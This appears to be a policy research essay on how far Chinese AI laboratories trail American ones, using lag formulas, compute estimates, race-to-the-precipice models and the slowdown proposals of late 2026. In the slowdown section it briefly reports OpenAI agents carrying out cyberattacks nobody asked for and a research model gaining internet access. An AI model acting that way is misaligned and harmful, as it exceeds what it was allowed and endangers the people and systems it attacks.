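On AISI's set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before. AISI also tests models in a simulated company network, where they must plan and carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, but long tasks are closer to what a real attacker does.

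The lag on AISI's tests was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since narrowed. In December 2026 AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new networks with stronger defences. It concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the April preview, a Chinese company matched the preview's hacking ability in about six and a half months, slightly sooner than scaling01's forecast for overall ability.

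### What the lag formula predicts

In the race models, the follower's lag in years is L = ln r / ln G, where r is the leader's input divided by the follower's and G is the factor by which inputs grow each year. Companies train AI models, so the best value for r is probably the ratio between laboratories. Parrack estimated that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

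G is the yearly growth in compute multiplied by the yearly growth in what each unit of compute achieves. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, an increase of about fourfold each year (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, so each unit of compute achieves 2.8 times as much each year. G is therefore about 11.

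| American advantage in | r | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of leading laboratories | 3.5 | 6 months |
| National compute | 7 | 10 months |
| Private investment in 2025 | 23 | 16 months |

The first row fits the measured lags well. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which would put that prediction between 5 and 8 months. But the agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because using national compute instead would have predicted too long a lag. The formula also assumes that the two sides are equally skilled and that neither copies the other, and errors in those assumptions could cancel out.

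The formula explains why a large spending advantage gives only a short lead in AI, where inputs grow about elevenfold a year. For the lag to reach nine months at current growth rates, the leading American laboratories' advantage would have to rise from 3.5 times to about 6 times, which is possible if export controls tighten and Chinese companies lose access to rented chips. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, the lag would be seven months even with the same advantage.

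### How the followers catch up

Chinese laboratories do not have to repeat everything the leaders did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better methods. The cost of training a model to any given level of performance keeps falling, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A developer with a fixed budget can also train a better model each year (the performance effect). The biggest spenders benefit too, so they can stay ahead while everyone else reaches their old position.

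At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, better methods alone would cut the compute needed to match a given model to about a third after one year and an eighth after two. A rival that could not afford to train the original model can therefore often afford to train an equivalent one soon afterwards.

This helps Chinese laboratories only if they know the better methods. If they had to rediscover every method, and their methods were always as old as their models, efficiency gains would help the leader as much as the follower. Only the growth of compute would then let the follower catch up, and the lag would be ln 3.5 / ln 4 years, or about 11 months. If they can use current methods, the lag is six months. By this estimate, the free movement of ideas shortens the lag by up to about five months, an amount equal to most of the measured lag.

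Ideas spread through papers, conferences and people who change jobs, and sometimes a product reveals the main idea behind it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Other developers now knew that the approach worked, much as Soviet leaders knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025 and published its method.

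A company can download an open-weight model, study how it is built and train it further. The leading Chinese laboratories publish most of their models, so they can learn from each other, and a good result at one company helps the others. They get much less from American companies, whose best models are closed. American developers can also download Chinese models, so this sharing narrows the American lead only to the extent that Chinese companies have more to learn.

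Developers can learn from a stronger closed model through distillation, which means sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training their own model on them. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced such collection to Chinese laboratories, according to scaling01, but nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. If distillation let a developer match a model for 65% of the original cost, the average for the imitators Mansfield studied, the predicted lag would fall from six months to four.

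The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. This makes sense if American models refuse many hacking requests, because a model trained on their answers would then learn less about hacking than about other subjects. But GLM-5.2 does not fit the pattern, since CAISI found it four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. The American measures against distillation announced in November 2026 should provide a better test. If the lag grows in 2027 at companies whose supply of chips has not changed, distillation was probably important.

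Some of the catching up may also be an illusion. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, nearly as much as the 147.4 of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its model with less than a hundredth as much compute. Better methods over five months explain a factor of about 1.5. The rest could come from Grok 4's inefficiency, from distillation, or from DeepSeek having tuned its model to the kind of public benchmark that makes up the index. Epoch AI also describes its estimate of Grok 4's compute as speculative.

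scaling01 estimates from the Artificial Analysis index that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. We would expect this if catching up is cheap, but scaling01 notes that the comparison uses the two Chinese laboratories that improved fastest, and choosing them after the fact exaggerates the trend.

### Compute and rank among American developers

Comparing American laboratories is a second test of whether money predicts leadership. They work under the same laws, hire from the same pool of researchers and can all buy advanced chips, so the effect of differences in compute should be clearer in their results. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five of them used at the end of 2025, and it scores their models in its index.

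| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 156.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 155.1 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147.4 |

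Ranking the companies by compute gives the same order as ranking them by score, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the result is fragile, because the scores of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta differ by less than their margins of error, as do several of the compute estimates. Google DeepMind's compute estimate, for example, ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Grok 4 is also much older than the other models, which makes SpaceXAI look worse than it should.

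The table leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161, which would put Anthropic first even though its supply of compute is only the third largest. Anthropic was also first in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

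The lag formula suggests why the order is unstable. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, a lead of less than two months at current growth rates. Laboratories release new models every few weeks or months, so any release can change which one leads. The same calculation puts Meta about three months behind OpenAI and SpaceXAI about five. Among companies with enough compute to compete for first place, skill and timing seem to decide which one holds it.

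Companies with more compute do not always release better models. When it came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Meta's Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index. Its developer, Moonshot, almost certainly has much less compute than Meta, because all the companies in China share about 2 million H100-equivalents. The compute used to train a single model is an even weaker predictor of its performance. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher.

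These national and company figures also combine different uses. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving about a billion users, and the rest went to research and training. A company with a popular product can therefore have a larger total than a rival but less compute for research and training.

Success also brings in compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has secured more compute in response to rapidly growing demand for its models, and that SpaceX now rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. The use of those chips has passed from a company with weaker models to companies with stronger ones, so a developer's compute depends partly on its rank, as in the race models.

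### What could make money count for more

Public rankings can leave out some of the capability that a larger budget buys. Epoch AI notes that leading American companies do not always release their most capable models. Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and selected organisations access on April 7, but the general public did not get a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, until June. A comparison of public models in May would have underestimated the American frontier by more than three months. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks that American companies hold theirs back longer, partly because they test them more thoroughly for safety.

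Mythos Preview has about 10 trillion parameters, according to rumours repeated by scaling01, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If only the richest laboratories can train models as large as Mythos Preview and they keep the best ones to themselves, the true lag could grow while the measured lag stays the same.

The lag also doesn't measure quantity. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run seven times as many copies, or run them faster, has an advantage. For a task such as searching all of a country's software for flaws, the number of copies may matter as much as the quality of each.

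The largest change could come from AI that does research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the test mainly measured judgement about what to try. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

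Until now, a shortage of researchers has limited what extra research money can achieve, and part of the money has gone on higher pay. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a laboratory that can buy compute can buy research labour too. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the square root of researchers times compute. A laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute and the same number of people works 1.9 times as fast, which matches Parrack's estimate. If AI does the researchers' work, the laboratory has 3.5 times as much of both labour and compute, and works 3.5 times as fast. China's large supply of trained researchers would then be a smaller advantage than it is today.

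The effect on the lag depends on whether Chinese laboratories could use research models as good as the American ones. If the gain measured by Jaffe and Sherburn continued and applied to all research, it would multiply effective inputs sixteenfold each year, on top of the elevenfold growth from other sources. With equally good models, the Chinese lag would fall from six months to three, because inputs would be growing so much faster. If each side relied on its own models, the Chinese models would be as far behind as everything else and the lag would stay at six months, but American laboratories would have about 15 times the effective inputs of Chinese ones, compared with 3.5 times today.

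Neither result is a forecast, because nobody knows whether the gain will continue at this pace, and eight tasks may not represent the large, expensive experiments that matter most at the frontier. A model that wastes fewer experiments also helps a laboratory that has few chips. Still, the calculation shows that access to the best research models could soon matter as much as access to chips, and that a leader with automated researchers could have a much larger lead in performance even if its lead in time stayed the same.

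## Whether a spending gap is a reason to race

Governments that point to a rival's research budget usually want to spend more and move faster themselves. For AI, the argument for doing so needs five claims to be true:

1. The gap is real.
2. More spending will produce a lead, or keep one.
3. The lead will bring a lasting advantage.
4. The rival will not slow down.
5. The extra danger of hurrying is worth accepting.

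A government that was 80% sure of each of the five claims, for unrelated reasons, would be only 33% sure that all five were true. The claims are also connected, because the more a small lead in AI matters, the more danger each side will accept to get it. Evidence that a small lead matters a lot is therefore also evidence that the race is dangerous.

### What money could add to the lead

The research spending totals that alarmed Washington in 2026 are poor evidence for an AI race. China leads by 2%, and that lead depends on the exchange rate. American companies spend perhaps eight times as much on AI as Chinese ones, so if either country should worry about a gap in AI spending, it is China.

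Americans who want to race therefore tend to cite the narrow performance gap. Impressions of that gap have changed more than measurements of it. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalled that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, and reported in July 2026 that it had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Epoch AI's index has never shown a lead close to three years, and it still placed Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the models behind the July alarm, months behind.

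Dan Wang has recently become more confident in the American position. Wang used to think that China was better placed to win in the long run, because it has more electricity and more researchers and works harder at putting AI to use across its economy. In a November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, Wang writes that the gap in compute is still widening and that Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Wang adds that Chinese founders have to fear their own government and sell into a weak economy. If Wang is right, the American lead is unlikely to vanish soon, which is a reason for less haste, although the essay encourages Americans to pull further ahead.

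By the lag formula, stretching the lead from about six months to a year would take 11 times the rival's compute instead of 3.5 times. American laboratories would have to triple their compute on top of the growth already under way. Cutting the rival's chip supply to a third would have the same effect. People who want a longer lead therefore often care more about export controls than about research budgets.

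### What a lead would be worth

The best-known case for staying well ahead is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly, until they far exceed human abilities. A country with such systems a year or two before its rivals might have as decisive a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He also argues that a comfortable lead makes development safer, because the leader can use part of it to solve safety problems, whereas a leader who is two months ahead has no time to spare.

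Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China could get the chips, he argued, both countries would have such AI, and China could combine it with its huge industrial base to take a commanding lead. If China couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead at least for a while, and might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from export controls, though that does not make the argument wrong.

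The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, which depends less on a sudden breakthrough than on scale. It therefore recommends building data centres faster and exporting American chips and models to allies. These measures are partly a plan to spread the technology, and a country could carry them out without being first to develop any particular model.

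In *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to a later Amodei essay, Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead should be in, how large it has to be, and how a slightly better model leads to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, he adds, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it.

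The American monopoly on the atomic bomb and Japan's lead in memory chips were both temporary, which supports Bauschard's doubts. Supporters of racing can reply that neither bombs nor memory chips helped design their successors, while AI models already do some of the work of AI research. If American laboratories kept their best research models to themselves, their advantage could grow much larger even if their rivals stayed the same number of months behind.

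The third claim therefore depends mainly on how far AI can automate research and whether the follower can get equally good research models. A government could look for evidence on both before deciding to race, but a national spending total has no bearing on either.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its developer a decisive advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. If two rival governments both expect that advantage, the one that is behind has reason to sabotage or attack the leader's project before it succeeds, and both have reason to neglect control of the systems they are building. A successful project would also give whoever ran it enormous power, which could undermine democracy in the winning country.

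### Whether the rival will slow down

Katzke and Futerman argue that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does.

Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 1, a disaster leaves everyone with 0, and holding back together is worth 0.8 to each country. If racing carries a 30% chance of disaster, a country that races alone can expect 0.7, so it would rather hold back as long as its rival does. If the chance is 10%, racing alone is worth 0.9, so each country has a reason to break an agreement to hold back. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that cooperation is achievable therefore holds only if the danger is large and both governments believe it is.

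Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty between equals would hold, because a country that broke it could pull ahead within months. He wants the United States to build a clear lead first and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint. But China would see the American effort to get ahead long before it received the offer.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that the Chinese government is pursuing superintelligence to dominate its rivals, and argues that American talk of a race could create one. Governments have misjudged rivals before, as with Soviet missiles and Japan's Fifth Generation project.

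Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers have different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as competing on other kinds of progress, because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. Wang reports that Beijing has focused on using AI in manufacturing, and that some Chinese researchers think combining models with robots is a better route to general intelligence than improving models alone.

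This evidence is weaker than it looks. If a shortage of chips explains part of the difference, Chinese developers might change course when the shortage eases. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, have said publicly that their companies aim for artificial general intelligence. A government can also want a decisive advantage without announcing it. Still, the claim that China will race whatever the United States does needs its own evidence, and American officials have seldom tested it by making an offer. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

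### How close rivals take more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The project then succeeds with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

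A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It stays out of the race when the second amount is at least as large as the first, which works out as

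s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the follower to undercut it, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. When e is 0.5, a leader who is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the follower closes the gap to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower stays out and takes no risk in either case, but the leader takes more risk because the follower is closer.

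Less enmity also helps. With a gap of 0.1, reducing e from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.5.

Aschenbrenner's case for a comfortable lead fits this model, because a larger lead (Δ) is safer. But the model fixes each team's capability in advance, so it cannot show what happens when one side tries to widen its lead and the other speeds up in response. If both double their spending, the gap may stay the same while enmity rises, and the leader then takes more risk.

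A larger gap may not always be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which a moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a result from similar work in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. One explanation is that a bitter rival far behind has little to lose by taking risks. The benefit of a bigger American lead over China would then depend on how hostile China believed the United States to be.

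### What knowing about a rival does to risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know more or less about each other. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and μ. A larger μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
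|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when neither side knows its own ability or its rival's, which Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. Such ignorance is hardly a workable policy, since governments and laboratories know something about their own abilities. Given that knowledge, learning about the rival can raise or lower the risk.

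Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why by adding luck. In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, a state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

P = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. If one state is 0.2 ahead, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. Decisiveness tends to be high when a technology is a clear next step from an existing one, and low when researchers have to search for an idea that works.

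When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a tiny lead is likely to settle it. Openness about progress is therefore usually safer than secrecy, but more dangerous in very decisive races.

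It is unclear which kind of race AI is. American laboratories overtake each other every few weeks, which suggests that luck and timing matter a lot. Automated research could make the race more decisive by letting a small lead grow. Governments that believe this will act as though the race is decisive, so the belief can lead them to take more risks even if it is wrong.

False information about a rival is also dangerous because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety. Their example is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The project's scientists showed that such a fire was very unlikely, but some still worried until after the first test. The government pressed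 on partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made. According to a 1947 Newsweek article, Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

The models also usually assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser affect safety too, the race became more dangerous as the loser's influence grew, because each side gains less from being careful when the other can still cause a disaster. In AI, followers release powerful models too, often with open weights, so winning would not protect the leader from a follower's carelessness.

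### The slowdowns of late 2026

By autumn 2026 the leading American companies were describing their own pace as a danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also wanted to keep American export controls, and called an outright pause infeasible and undesirable because he thought authoritarian states must not build such AI first.

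Critics of Anthropic's plan to slow AI development quickly raised the race with China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump against the plan. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answered that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. To help restrain China, Amodei backs three bills on chips and chipmaking.

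On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

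The United States would lose about a fifth of a seven-month lead only if its whole industry stopped for six weeks while Chinese companies carried on at full speed, and neither happened. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were only slightly behind, kept working. Chinese laboratories also learn from American models, so a delay at the frontier leaves them with less to copy.

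In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay set Anthropic back at all, since the company might have finished one round of pretraining and needed the computers for later stages of training anyway.

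Other measures would use up more of the lead. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effects on two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed limiting the share of compute that companies may spend on making models more capable.

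| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 1% |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to 37 days | 7–17% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2–5 months | 29–71% |
| 15% limit on compute for capabilities research | About a year | 170% |

The last column assumes that all American companies adopt the measure and Chinese companies do not slow down at all. The waiting periods have limited effects because researchers can keep using the best model they already have. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The project also favours much slower development, and the milestones it models have not yet been reached.

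Export controls could offset some of this delay. By the lag formula, making up for five months would require raising the American advantage in compute by a factor of about 2.7, from 3.5 times to more than 9. That is a large increase, but tighter limits on smuggled and rented chips would provide part of it.

Lifland agrees with Amodei on many of the proposed rules but not on how long safety work will take. The AI Futures Project thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than a seven-month lead would allow. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refuses, the project wants the United States to resume research, but as slowly as it can without losing.

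Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a common defence of continuing, that a company should not stop alone if it thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its hands and 60% in anyone else's. But every competitor can believe the same about itself, and in the models, the resulting race would lower both percentages.

### Proposals for shared limits

OpenAI also slowed down that autumn, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

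A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, set out two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said companies should agree on "evolving limits" to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. In a commentary with the same title, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about technology and education, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

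Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words or word fragments that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. A shared limit would forbid companies from training models with a perplexity below an agreed level until the companies met a certain standard for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

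Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, found several problems with the proposal. Companies could cheat, for example by training a capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would seem very weak. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep inventing better training methods without using them, then jump ahead when someone relaxed the limit. Pachocki did not name anyone to enforce the limit. Larsen and colleagues still thought the proposal would do good if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

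Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. This public comparison between two fierce competitors is a small step, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this kind of information to lower the risk in all but the most decisive races.

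None of these proposals binds Chinese companies. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, examines a bargain that might. The follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap is moderate, because a leader far ahead has little reason to share and a follower close behind has little reason to give up. On that view, trying for the longest possible lead could prevent an agreement.

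### Better warnings than a budget

A useful warning sign should change before the rival gets ahead and be able to show that the fear is unfounded. Total research spending fails on both counts. It takes years to affect results, it combines spending on AI with spending on cars and chemicals, and a government can usually choose an exchange rate that makes the gap look alarming.

For AI, several narrower measures would serve better.

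| Indicator | What a change would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory | China will soon be able to make more strong AI chips | Misses smuggled and rented chips |
| Compute at the leading laboratories on each side | The lag will probably grow or shrink | Estimates are uncertain |
| Lag on unpublished tests of long tasks | The follower has caught up or fallen back | Covers only models that testers can use |
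| Share of compute spent on improving models | A laboratory is speeding up, before any release | Needs auditors inside the company |
| Skill of unreleased models at AI research | A short lead may start to grow | Companies keep it secret |

The formula predicts that if the American laboratories' compute advantage fell from 3.5 times to 2 times, the lag would shrink from about six months to three and a half. A government could decide in advance that such a fall would justify action, and test the prediction against measured lags. It could not do this with a country's total research spending, because nobody knows how much of a lead a given total should produce.

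Larsen and Dean's proposal would supply some of the missing data by having companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In their illustrative example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Two companies with the same total compute could be in very different positions if one used nearly all of it to serve customers. The figures would be useful as a warning about China only if Chinese companies accepted auditors, which they have no reason to do unless American companies do the same.

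Outsiders can collect some of the evidence without anyone's permission. Satellite photographs can show roughly how large a data centre is, and testers can evaluate open-weight models as soon as a company publishes them. The people making the estimates should not stand to gain funding from an alarming answer, as the American air force did during the missile gap.
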